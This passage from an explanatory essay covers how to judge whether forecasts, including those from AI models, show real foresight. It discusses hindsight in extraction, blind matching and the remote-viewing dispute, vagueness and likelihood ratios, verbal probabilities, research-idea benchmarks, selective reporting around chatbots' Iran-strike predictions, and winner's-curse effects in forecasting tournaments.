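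The scorers also knew the outcomes when they judged how difficult each prediction was. In 1964 Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Arb first rated this prediction difficult and later lowered the rating to 3, which took one of Clarke's hits out of the strictest category. Karnofsky disagreed because he finds the prediction impressive. Anyone used to mobile phones will struggle to judge how surprising it would have seemed in 1964.

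Heinlein's predictions show why an extractor needs to read everything. In one text he predicted that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would conquer it, along with cancer and tooth decay. An extractor who reads only the first text will record a hit.

Language models can speed up the extraction of predictions from a text. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had two OpenAI models do this for a newspaper article by Asimov. GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article, even with settings meant to make its output repeatable. The reasoning model o1 found 12 to 17. In a representative run, a model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave seven of them the same score as Arb. Some of that agreement arose because Spicer had adjusted the prompt to bring the scores closer to Arb's. Both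 models are long out of date, and newer ones may be more consistent. But if the list changes from run to run, an evaluator who runs the model several times and keeps the most flattering list is again choosing claims after the event.

### Remote viewing and the blind judge

An evaluator with a complete list of claims must still compare loosely worded text with events. Parapsychologists faced this problem in the 1970s, when the physicists Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) were studying "remote viewing", an alleged ability to describe distant places without any known sense. Scientists generally regard remote viewing as pseudoscience, but the dispute over how to score the descriptions is relevant to scoring any free text.

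*Remote Viewing Revisited* (Marks, 1982) describes a typical trial. One experimenter drives to a place such as a church or a railway station. At an agreed time the subject, who stayed behind, describes the place into a tape recorder. The experimenter then returns and takes the subject to the site, where everyone finds plenty of similarities to the description. David Marks, a psychologist who became the best-known critic of this research, had tried it and found it compelling and occasionally "eerie".

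In *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances*, Puthoff and Targ presented experiments as evidence about an unknown channel of perception. They gave a judge the transcripts from a whole series of trials, and the judge visited each site and ranked all the transcripts by how well they fitted it. A description vague enough to fit every site earns no credit under this method, because the other sites serve as decoys.

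Marks and Kammann (1978), in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, repeated the experiments and could not confirm the results. They suspected that SRI's judges had matched the transcripts using stray remarks in them. In one transcript, an experimenter encouraged the subject by saying "Nothing like having 3 successes behind you", which shows that it was the fourth trial. The remark would help only someone who knew the order of the sites, and the judge had received a list of them in that order. Puthoff at first denied this, then wrote to Marks in 1980 that it had happened by mistake.

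Marks tested the explanation by what he called remote judging. People in New Zealand, about 12,000 km from the sites, got the stray remarks and the target lists but none of the descriptions. For one series of nine trials, they matched transcripts to places exactly as well as SRI's judge had. For six transcripts from another series, where a perfect score was 6 and higher scores were worse, three remote judges scored 8, 8 and 10, and SRI's judge scored 9. One of these transcripts includes the traveller's parting words, "I'll see you in church". The place was a merry-go-round, and the next target was a church. One remote judge took the remark literally and swapped the two places, but matched the other four transcripts correctly, for a score of 8.

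Puthoff, Targ and Tart (1979), in *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments*, answered with a new test. The psychologist Charles Tart removed from the transcripts every remark he thought could help a judge match them to the sites. He then shuffled the transcripts and the sites and gave them to a judge who did not know the series. She matched seven of the nine transcripts correctly, a result that guessing would produce about once in 10,000 tries.

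This is a serious reply, because the effect remained after Tart removed the suspected cause. But it depends on how well he edited the transcripts, which outsiders could not check. Marks had asked for the full set for years and still did not have it in 1982. Tart's choice of judge is another weakness. He tested two candidates on five transcripts from another successful series and chose the one who matched all five, while the other matched one. If any cues remained in those transcripts, this test would have selected the person who was better at using them.

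Marks lists six reports of carefully controlled studies that found no effect, one of them his own work with Richard Kammann, and argues that the successful replications all had flaws. He is a party to the dispute, and he had to withdraw an accusation that SRI had picked its published trials from a longer series. Targ (2019), in *What Do We Know about Psi?*, still maintains that many of the SRI results were statistically significant, which was never really in doubt. The disagreement is over what the judges were responding to, and the New Zealand studies show that stray remarks were enough to produce such results.

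### How many matches are impressive

A great advantage of blind matching is that its chance baseline is easy to calculate. If a judge has to match five texts to five periods, using each period once, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible matchings. Only one is entirely correct, so a judge who guesses has a 1 in 120 chance of a perfect score.

| Correct matches | Ways to get them | Chance by guessing |
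|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 36.7% |
| 1 | 45 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8% |

With five texts, exactly four correct matches are impossible, because the last text would have to go with the last period. Three correct matches are weak evidence of foresight, since a guesser does at least that well 9% of the time. With eight texts, a guesser gets four or more right only 1.9% of the time, so a forecaster can be wrong about half the periods and still show some evidence of foresight.

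Using each text only once also removes an error that Marks found in an experiment with minerals. Participants typed descriptions of a hidden specimen, one of ten, and a panel of judges picked the right specimen in 8 of 33 trials, against 3.3 expected by chance. But the participants tended to describe opals and salt whatever the specimen was. Those two were the target in ten trials and accounted for five of the eight hits. In the other 23 trials, eight descriptions also fitted opal or salt best, and the judges were right only three times, about as often as expected by chance. A model that warns of cyberattacks every month will likewise look prophetic in any month with a large attack. In a one-to-one matching test, the repeated warning gives the model no advantage because all five texts contain it.

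### Using the design on AI output

Suppose a model has written an outlook at the start of each of five months, and an evaluator wants to know whether the outlooks show any foresight. Whoever extracts the predictions should not know the outcomes, and the easiest way to ensure this is to extract them on the day each outlook appears. For older outlooks, the extractor can be a language model without search whose training text ends before the month the outlook covers. The extractor should list every claim definite enough to check, keep each "if" and "may", and use a fixed rule to set deadlines for undated claims. If the lists vary between runs, the evaluator can merge several runs before anyone looks at the outcomes.

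Someone else, who has not read the outlooks, should summarise what happened in each month. Marks criticises a remote-viewing study by Brenda Dunne and John Bisaha because the judges worked from one photograph of each site, and somebody had selected the photographs after the subjects gave their descriptions. That person could have picked the view that fitted best. Similarly, an evaluator who has just read a warning about ports will tend to put the port closure at the top of the summary for April.

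Cues must also be removed, which is harder with news than with tape transcripts. A judge can easily date an outlook that mentions "last month's rate cut". Even without such remarks, an outlook written on 1 May reflects April's news, much of which will still be in the news in May. As a check suggested by Marks's remote judging, evaluators can give a second judge only the background passages, with every claim about the future removed. If that judge can match them to the right months, a good score on the full outlooks is no evidence of foresight. Evaluators can also score a dummy forecaster that predicts only that last month's stories will continue, and credit the model only for doing better.

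Testing a single claim requires decoy outcomes. The judge sees "a cyberattack will disrupt a logistics firm this spring" beside reports of events from five different springs, with the dates removed. One report is from the right spring, and the judge picks the one that best fits the claim. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. If three of the five springs had an attack that fits equally well, the claim was too broad to deserve much credit. The decoys must be as detailed as the real outcome. The test works best with a judge who does not already know the outcome, since one who remembers the news may recognise the right year.

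For lists of research ideas, papers from outside the forecast period can serve as decoys. In an invented example, a model proposes 20 ideas in early 2025, and a judge matches nine of them to papers published later that year. The judge then applies the same matching rule, without seeing the dates, to an equal number of papers from 2022. If eight ideas match those, the model was mostly listing what its field always works on. Because repeating a published idea is not foresight, the older papers can stay in the test even though some were probably in the model's training text.

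If only two ideas match the older papers, the nine matches with later papers are better evidence of foresight. They still don't prove it, because a model trained on text up to 2024 will favour topics that were fashionable that year, and so will people writing papers in 2025. A list of ideas that researchers in the field wrote in early 2025 would be a better comparison.

### Foresight that nobody was looking for

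A good objection to all this is that the most valuable foresight is about things nobody thought to ask about, so no test designed in advance would contain it, and people can find it only by looking back. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and photographs and to read passages from books. Karnofsky thinks the prediction would have been impressive even in 2004. Someone writing forecasting questions in 1964 would probably not have included one about reading on a telephone.

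Outcome-blind extraction solves much of this problem. The extractor writes down every claim without having to know which will turn out to matter, and Asimov's sentence about phones is definite enough to go on any complete list. Such a list may still miss an idea so new that the extractor cannot make sense of it. Armstrong's rule gives no credit for these ideas, on the grounds that nobody could have acted on them. That is right for deciding whether to rely on a forecaster, but less clearly right for judging whether the forecaster understood something that others did not.

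A striking find in an old text can be a reason to look further. Suppose someone searches the past output of 50 models and finds one with a run of remarkable hits about shipping. Among 50 models, one was likely to have such a run by luck. But the evaluator can easily ask that model for ten new claims about shipping, each specific enough that a forecaster without skill would have a 30% chance of getting it right. Such a forecaster would get seven or more right only about 1% of the time. Because the evaluator chose the model before asking for the new claims, this figure doesn't need to be adjusted for the other 49.

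Kurzweil has put one of his predictions to a test of this kind. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether, by 2029, a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to convince people that it is human. They negotiated detailed rules for the test beforehand. Kurzweil has since argued that his vision of the future will still have been "essentially correct" if a computer passes only in 2033, though he acknowledges that Kapor would then win the bet.

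## Vague wording and the number of events that can fulfil it

Outcome-blind extraction and judging keep hindsight out of a test, but a model can still do well if almost anything would fulfil its claims. The claim "Ports and logistics firms will come under growing pressure from attackers" would come true if ransomware closed a port, thieves copied a haulier's customer list, or staff merely got more phishing emails than the year before.

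The vagueness of a claim is the share of possible outcomes that would fulfil it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. This share is also the chance that a forecaster without skill would be right in making the claim. Some claims are vague because a key word, such as "pressure", has no clear limits. A clearly worded claim can also be vague in this sense if nearly any outcome would fulfil it, as with "at least one company in Europe will report a cyberattack in April".

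A forecast can be uncertain without being vague, because a probability can state the uncertainty exactly, as in "There is a 30% chance that a cyberattack will close a large European port for at least 24 hours before the end of June." "Ports will definitely face growing pressure" is vague, even though it expresses no doubt. A forecaster who is unsure can lower the probability or widen the claim, and the widened claim will look better afterwards.

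### How much one hit can prove

A hit is evidence of skill only if a skilled forecaster was more likely to get it than an unskilled one. The likelihood ratio measures this, and is the probability of the hit if the forecaster has skill divided by its probability if the forecaster has none. The first probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for a claim that comes true by chance 90% of the time, and at most 1/0.05, or 20, for one that comes true by chance 5% of the time.

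Suppose a reader puts the odds that a model has real foresight at 1 to 10. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of a hit gives the odds after it. The vague hit raises them to 1 to 9 at best, while the narrow one can raise them to 2 to 1. It would take 29 independent vague hits in a row to outweigh a single narrow one.

Real forecasters fall short of these limits because even skilled ones miss. If a skilled forecaster gets such narrow claims right 40% of the time and an unskilled one 5%, a hit multiplies the odds of skill by 0.40/0.05, or 8. A miss multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, so it lowers the odds much less than a hit raises them.

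The relevant chance is that somebody would have accepted the claim as fulfilled. Suppose a claim predicts a port closure in April, which has a 5% chance of happening. If the reader would also have accepted an attack on a shipping line, a railway, a customs system, a warehouse operator or a fuel terminal, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one of the six events happens is 26%. The largest possible ratio then falls from 20 to 3.8, even though the claim's wording is still narrow.

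### A personality sketch that fits everyone

People readily mistake a broad statement for a specific insight. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their hobbies, personal characteristics and ambitions. A week later, each student received a personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book. On average, students marked 10.2 statements as true of themselves. When asked to rate from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, 34 students gave it a 4 or a 5.

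Some of the statements are true of nearly anyone. All but one of the students agreed that they sometimes seriously doubt whether they have made the right decision. Another statement, which 34 students accepted, covers both possibilities by describing the reader as sociable at some times and reserved at others. An economic forecast of "growth, though with risks of a slowdown" covers both possibilities in the same way.

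The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4 as a test of personality. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than ratings of individual statements. Someone who finishes a long AI scenario and feels it "got the year right" is giving an overall rating.

Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, and *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* presents materials for producing it in class. Forer's remedy was to require predictions that differentiate among clients, because a sketch is informative about one student only if it fits that student better than the others. Decoy outcomes allow the same test of a forecast, which should fit what happened better than it fits the decoys.

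### What "probable" means to different readers

The words that express a probability can be vague too. In March 1951, US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls telling the head of the State Department's planning staff that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what chance they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

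Kent then proposed fixed odds for a handful of expressions. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark reports a survey of how 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers understood such words. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes an online quiz with more than 5,000 participants in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. Thimons (2026) tabulated the quiz answers in *Tidy Tuesday*.

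| Expression | Proposed odds | Survey of analysts | Online quiz, middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 80–100% | 90–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% | 60–80% | 60–85% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 10–30% | 5–30% |
| Might | None, only "possible" | No consensus | 15–60% |
| Serious possibility (survey) or realistic possibility (quiz) | Avoid such phrases | No consensus (25–95%) | 25–80% |

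The quiz participants were volunteers, mostly native English speakers from Britain and the United States, so other readers may differ even more. "Probable" has kept a fairly stable meaning. "Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of the 19 phrases in the quiz, although Kucharski notes that it officially means a 40–50% chance in Britain.

An evaluator can exploit this spread without giving any word an unusual meaning. Suppose a model calls ten events a "realistic possibility" and five of them happen. If the evaluator reads the phrase as 80% for those five and 25% for the rest, the model's average Brier score is about 0.05, which is excellent. If the evaluator reads it as 45% for all ten, the average is about 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time.

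Readers interpret probability words more accurately when the numerical range appears beside the word than when it is in a glossary. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. The participants' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average when they saw only words, and by 66% when the official range followed the word in brackets. A link to a table of definitions, or a definition that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, did not substantially improve the overlap. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a similar experiment with 1,202 participants, in which agreement was also better when people saw numbers, with or without the words.

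Evaluators can ask a current model for numbers. For older text that contains only words, they can assign one number to each expression before they learn any outcomes, and use that number for both hits and misses.

### Matching research ideas to later papers

A forecast's breadth is hardest to control when the forecast is a research idea, because nobody can list beforehand every paper that would fulfil it. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) presents IdeaForecastBench, a benchmark that compares models' ideas with papers that appeared later. It covers 52 machine learning topics, such as medical imaging and reinforcement learning, at 12 monthly cutoff dates from July 2024 to June 2025. Each combination of a topic and a date is an episode, for a total of 624.

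In each episode, a model receives material from the topic's papers up to the cutoff and proposes five ideas, each naming a problem and an approach. Papers can fulfil these ideas if researchers first posted them between the cutoff and the end of the third month after it. For a cutoff of 1 July 2024, that means 2 July to 31 October. The pools of eligible papers contain 313 papers on average, and the largest has 1,722.

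A program first picks the ten papers whose text is most similar to each idea. A model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then compares the idea with the title and abstract of each paper and gives three scores from 0 to 3:

- Problem: whether the paper addresses the same research problem.
- Method: whether it uses a similar technical approach.
- Specificity: how far it realises what was new in the idea.

A paper counts as a match if the problem and method scores add up to at least 5 and the specificity score is at least 2. Each paper can earn credit for only one idea per episode.

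An example from an earlier version of the test, which used a different judge, shows how fine the distinction can be. The idea was to search automatically for "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), using planned tactics over several turns of conversation. Two papers from October 2024 each scored 3 for problem and 2 for method. The judge accepted the paper whose method chose among seven ready-made attacks, giving it 2 for specificity. It rejected the other, whose method discovered strategies from scratch, giving it 1.

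The main measure is the hit rate, the share of episodes in which at least one of the five ideas has a match. This is lenient because each idea is compared with ten papers, which gives 50 chances of a match per episode. If an irrelevant paper had a 2% chance of being counted as a match, and the comparisons were independent, 64% of episodes would contain a hit by luck. Li and colleagues tested 21 forecasting setups, but none was deliberately unskilled, so the real rate of lucky matches is unknown.

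### Did the better score come from broader ideas?

The best results came from a strategy called Summary, in which a model condenses up to 60 recent papers into one paragraph and forecasts from that paragraph alone. With this strategy, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a hit rate of 0.756 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, had a hit rate of 0.949. This is surprising because GPT-4.1 is more capable at most tasks. The share of all five ideas that earned credit was much lower, at 0.297 for GPT-4.1 and 0.528 for Qwen2.5-7B.

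Li and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-7B's ideas might simply be broader. They sampled 832 ideas and had GPT-4.1-mini rate each one without access to any later papers, the match results or the name of the model that wrote it. The ratings covered how specific the problem, method and setting were, and whether the idea could be tested. The breadth score runs from 0 (narrowest) to 12 (broadest). With the Summary strategy, GPT-4.1's ideas averaged 3.58 and Qwen2.5-7B's averaged 6.58.

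Broader ideas matched more often. The match rate rose from 0.205 among the narrowest ideas to 0.229 and 0.347 in the middle groups and 0.406 among the broadest. But the correlation between an idea's breadth and whether it matched was weak, at 0.17.

The same pattern appears when each model's forecasting strategies are set side by side:

| Strategy | What the model forecasts from | GPT-4.1: breadth | GPT-4.1: hit rate | Qwen2.5-7B: breadth | Qwen2.5-7B: hit rate |
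|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Up to 20 recent abstracts | 1.08 | 0.487 | 3.87 | 0.571 |
| Retrieval | Up to 20 relevant past papers | 1.87 | 0.696 | 5.04 | 0.769 |
| Memory | Notes on older work and recent abstracts | 2.50 | 0.729 | 5.60 | 0.869 |
| Topic Trend | Clusters of active topics | 3.06 | 0.625 | 5.06 | 0.745 |
| Summary | One paragraph | 3.58 | 0.756 | 6.58 | 0.949 |

Excluding Topic Trend, which often produced fewer than five ideas, each broader strategy had a higher hit rate in both models. Summary's advantage over Direct is therefore open to the same doubt as Qwen2.5-7B's advantage over GPT-4.1. A model given only a paragraph about its field has few details to build a narrow idea from.

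But breadth is probably not the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-7B's Direct ideas were about as broad as GPT-4.1's Summary ideas, but their hit rate was much lower (0.571 against 0.756). The broadest ideas, with a breadth score of 7.98, came from a specially trained forecaster whose hit rate was only 0.545. Both comparisons are imperfect because the strategies give the models different information, and the judge saw method descriptions from the trained forecaster with a median length of four words.

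Li and colleagues decline to estimate how much of the gap between the models is due to breadth. The two models' breadth scores overlap so little that few of their ideas are comparable. They suggest that a better experiment would use narrower and broader versions of the same idea and compare each version with the same papers. A separate problem is that some models' training data may have included the later papers.

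They also argue that the small effect of a stricter specificity threshold does not show that breadth hardly matters. Requiring a specificity score of 3 instead of 2 for a match shrinks Qwen2.5-7B's lead in hit rate only from 0.19 to 0.16, but the score measures how closely a paper carries out the idea, and a broad idea is easy to carry out completely. To take an invented example, a paper can fully realise "train language models to check their own reasoning" because the idea specifies so little. The judge's instructions do call for a low score when an idea is generic enough to fit loosely, but the judge sees the paper when applying this rule.

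The choice of threshold can still change the result greatly. Under the stricter rule, the Summary hit rate of the newer Qwen3.5-9B falls from 0.532 to 0.050. Someone could truthfully report that this model anticipated research in about half the episodes or in one in twenty, depending on the threshold.

### Whether people agree on a match

Human judges would not easily settle the matter. In an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues, eight people judged 340 pairs of ideas and papers without seeing the model judge's verdicts. Thirty of the pairs had verdicts from at least two people, and their agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.135. Kappa is 0 when people agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.135 means they agreed about 57% of the time.

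These people judged only about 46% of the model judge's matches correct. In a previous round, a single expert had accepted 36 of 40 matches (90%) after reconsidering disagreements with the judge while able to see its reasons. The samples differed, so the drop may have more than one cause, but reading a fluent argument for a match can clearly influence a reviewer.

These figures do not give the current benchmark's error rate, because they come from an earlier set of forecasts with a different model as judge. The human judges also had only brief instructions, while the model had a detailed scale with examples. Still, the disagreement suggests that even people who work in the field do not yet agree on what it means for a paper to fulfil an idea.

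### Two other definitions of a match

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score instead of a yes-or-no decision. The benchmark gives a model the earlier papers that most influenced a real paper and has it write that paper's title and abstract. A model judge then rates the similarity of the written abstract to the real one from 1 to 10. Because there is only one target, a broad idea gets no credit for fitting many other papers. However, a model also gets no credit for correctly anticipating somebody else's paper.

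The benchmark also provides scores for comparison. A random paper from the same category scores 1.27 on average, one of the influential earlier papers scores 4.31, and a paraphrase of the real abstract scores 10. GPT-5 scored 5.64, less than a quarter of the way from the earlier paper, which the model was given, to the paraphrase. Its score therefore shows little foresight, even though it may sound "more than half right". People also seem to agree better on this kind of question. When experts ranked abstracts by similarity, the judge agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with one another, with rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.57.

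*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) grades proposals with a Future Alignment Score. A program finds the ten later papers most similar to a proposal, a model rates how similar each one is, and the highest rating becomes the proposal's score. One good match is enough for a high score, so a proposal that resembles many papers has more chances to get one.

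The model under test also receives a research question. Another model derived this question from a real later paper, with instructions to leave out the paper's key ideas. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, scored 62.6 with the question alone. Adding the earlier papers that inspired the real one raised the score only to 63.0, and training the model on proposals reconstructed from published papers raised it to 69.7. Most of the score therefore comes from being given the question that researchers would go on to study.

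Broader wording probably doesn't explain all of the improvement from training. Experts preferred the trained model's proposals to the untrained model's. When they compared the trained model's proposals with ones derived from published papers, they preferred each kind 25 times and judged ten pairs to be tied. Experts would be unlikely to favour vague proposals like this. Wang and colleagues describe the score as a scalable signal, not a complete measure of quality.

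### When a broad forecast is useful

A broad forecast can be useful. A port manager told that attacks on logistics firms are likely to increase can test the backups without knowing which firm will be next. A research funder may care more about whether researchers are turning to a problem than about which method will appear in October. Although Kent proposed fixed odds for other terms, he wanted to keep the word "possible", without modifiers, for important events whose likelihood nobody could estimate, so that readers would make contingency plans.

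Precise wording also has drawbacks. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that his odds gave language a false exactness and that many readers would take in only the general idea anyway. When the evidence supports only a general direction for a field, a model would be wrong to name a particular method just to sound specific.

These are good reasons to make broad forecasts, but a forecast can be useful without showing skill. The port manager would have been right to test the backups even if the warning had come from a calendar that prints it every month. Li and colleagues therefore argue that hit rates need to be read together with how informative the forecasts are. If developers judge models by hit rate alone, the easiest way to raise a model's score is to make its forecasts less informative.

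A scoring rule can reward informativeness directly. One way is to take the log score of a forecast and subtract the log score that the chance baseline would have earned on the same claim. Consider two invented forecasters, both well calibrated:

| | Vague claims | Narrow claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chance baseline | 90% | 5% |
| Forecaster's probability, and share that come true | 95% | 40% |
| Points for a hit | +0.05 | +2.08 |
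| Points for a miss | −0.69 | −0.46 |
| Average points per claim | 0.017 | 0.556 |

The vague forecaster has the higher hit rate, 95% to 40%, but this score gives the narrow forecaster about 33 times as many points per claim. The vague forecaster still scores above zero, which is fair for someone who does slightly better than chance.

The weak point of this method is the baseline. If the narrow claims come true by chance 10% of the time, a hit is worth 1.39 points instead of 2.08, so an evaluator who wants a good result can argue for the lower baseline. For research ideas, evaluators could estimate the baseline by scoring a dummy forecaster that restates last year's popular topics.

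Forecasters can make broad and narrow claims together. A model might give a 90% chance that a cyberattack will disrupt some European logistics firm before the end of June, a 15% chance that an attack will close a large port, and a 3% chance that a port will stay closed for a week. The first forecast gives a port manager a general warning, and the other two can be used to test whether the model can predict anything more specific.

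## Counting hits and leaving out misses

A forecast can be narrow, clearly worded and honestly dated, and still mislead if someone picks it out afterwards from many that failed. Selective matching means choosing which forecast and event to report together after the outcome is known. The person reporting may be able to choose the forecast, the system that made it, the run, the time window or the event.

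These freedoms multiply. If six models each answer a question about cyberattacks three times, and someone compares the 18 answers with five later attacks, there are 90 chances for a lucky match.

### The chance of at least one hit

If each of k independent tries has probability p of succeeding by luck, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance of a hit per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
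|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The formula assumes independent tries. If ten copies of a model all name the same day for an event, they count as one try. If ten forecasters name ten different days, at most one can be right, and the chance that somebody is right is the sum of their separate chances.

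In an old swindle, the swindler writes to 1,024 people about a stock, telling half of them that it will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week, the swindler writes only to the 512 who got the correct call, again split in half. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct calls in a row. The swindler was certain to have one such reader left, and the eleventh call has a 50% chance of being wrong. The reader may work out that a guesser would get ten in a row once in 1,024 tries, but those odds apply only to a guesser chosen in advance.

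No letter in this scheme is vague, altered or backdated. The last reader could discover the trick only by learning about the other 1,023 people.

### Grok and the strike on Iran

In February 2026 the United States was building up forces near Iran while the two countries negotiated. On 25 February The Jerusalem Post published an exercise in which it asked four chatbots to "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran" and then pressed them to be more specific. The United States and Israel attacked on Saturday 28 February. These were the chatbots' answers:

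| Chatbot | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Refused to name a date | Early to mid-March as the riskiest period, then 7 or 8 March |
| Gemini (Google) | No date, only a series of diplomatic triggers | Between the evening of 4 March and the evening of 6 March |
| Grok (xAI) | 28 February | 28 February |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 1 March, with a danger window through 6 March | 3 March, US time |

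Within minutes of the attack, people online were saying that Grok had predicted it. Republic World's *Did AI Really Predict the Date of a US–Israel Strike on Iran?* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who owns xAI and the social network X, reacted to the claim. In a follow-up article, The Jerusalem Post said the claim spread partly because Grok is closely tied to X, where people were already sharing news of the attack.

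Together the chatbots had named eight of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March, and the ninth, 2 March, fell inside ChatGPT's danger window. If the attack had come on 5 March, Gemini would have been credited with predicting it. If it had come on 7 March, the credit would have gone to Claude, despite its initial refusal.

Suppose an attack came within those nine days and was equally likely on each. Grok, which named one day, had an 11% chance of being right, but there was an 89% chance that at least one chatbot had named the correct day.

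The timestamp was genuine, since the Post published the answers three days before the attack and the OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, still treats the strike as hypothetical. The selection happened on 28 February, when people sharing the viral claim singled out one of the four chatbots. Anyone could check the claim because the Post had printed all the answers. If a private user had asked the same four chatbots and posted only Grok's reply after the attack, nobody else would have known about the other three. Registries that log every forecast in advance can prevent this selective disclosure.

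Grok still deserves some credit. It named a single day and was right, although the news also contained reasons to expect a later date. A senior US official had told Reuters that US forces would not all be in place until mid-March. Grok also gave the same date in a second run, using a test version called Grok 4.20, so nobody had to choose between two Grok answers. ChatGPT's two runs gave different dates, so someone could have claimed a hit for either.

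The second run shows that Grok's answer was stable, but it isn't a second success, because a wrong answer would have been just as stable. If both runs had guessed independently among the nine days, the chance that both were right would have been one in 81. But both had the same news to work from, including talks in Geneva on 26 February and a deadline from President Trump that would expire between 1 and 6 March. If the second run followed the same reasoning to the same date, the chance that both were right was still one in nine.

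The prediction also matches the event less closely than it sounds. Grok predicted a *limited* US strike, depending on how the Geneva talks went, but Israel and the United States carried out a joint operation they had planned for months. Grok gave no probability, so its confidence can't be scored.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the hit supports a claim of skill. Suppose a skilled forecaster would have named the right day 30% of the time and a guesser 11% of the time. Grok's hit then multiplies the odds that Grok has this skill by 0.30/0.11, or 2.7, whether or not other chatbots took part. The other three chatbots matter if the claim is that chatbots in general can foresee attacks. Each miss multiplies the odds of that claim by 0.70/0.89, or 0.79, even if the chatbot named only one day. One hit and three misses together multiply them by 1.3, which is almost no evidence.

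### Gambling for first place

Forecasters who know that only the winner will get attention can take advantage of this by making surprising predictions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that giving honest probabilities is often a poor way to win a contest with prizes for the top few places. An earlier post on which Sempere collaborated gives the example of a contest with one prize and a question about Joe Biden's margin in Georgia. An entrant who predicts the most likely result gains little if it happens, because everyone else predicted it too. A surprising prediction will probably be wrong, but it wins outright if it is right.

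Some forecasting contestants try to maximize their chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who deliberately structured the answers "to maximize my probability of winning" and took into account how many rivals were likely to give similar answers.

Gambling helps a forecaster most when many questions depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about US politics in 2025, asked before the 2024 presidential election. In a version with invented numbers, each party has a 50% chance of winning, and each event asked about has a 90% chance of happening if the Republicans win and a 10% chance if the Democrats do.

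| Forecaster | Probability given to every event | Expected Brier score if Republicans win | Expected Brier score if Democrats win | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bets on Republicans | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Bets on Democrats | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but, whoever wins the election, can expect one of the gamblers to score higher. A developer who picks the top system from such a leaderboard will therefore pick a gambler.

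It isn't clear that current language models gamble in this way, and Paleka and colleagues note that the models' answers are not very consistent from one question to the next. But a model can benefit without a strategy, because if many models have different political leanings, one of them will happen to have leanings that match the outcome.

Whoever comes first in a comparison tends to be overrated, an effect called the winner's curse. A score combines skill and luck, and choosing the highest score selects for both. If bots are equally skilled and luck spreads their scores along a bell curve, the top scorer of ten will on average score 1.5 standard deviations above its true level, and the top scorer of 100 will score 2.5 above it.

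A tournament winner's score can reflect both skill and luck. In the spring 2026 tournament run by Metaculus, the best of 173 bots averaged 18.9 points per question relative to the other entrants. If all the bots had been equally skilled, the best would still have averaged about 6 points by luck, judging by the error bars of the leading bots. Most of the winner's score must therefore reflect skill, but the runner-up averaged 18.3, so the winner could easily have finished ahead of it by luck.

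The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and score it on another. Metaculus did this when it compared bots with professional forecasters. It selected its team of bots using questions the professionals had not answered. New questions do not help much if they depend on the same election as the old ones, so Paleka and colleagues recommend separate test periods, each with a different starting date.

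### Bots that made a fortune

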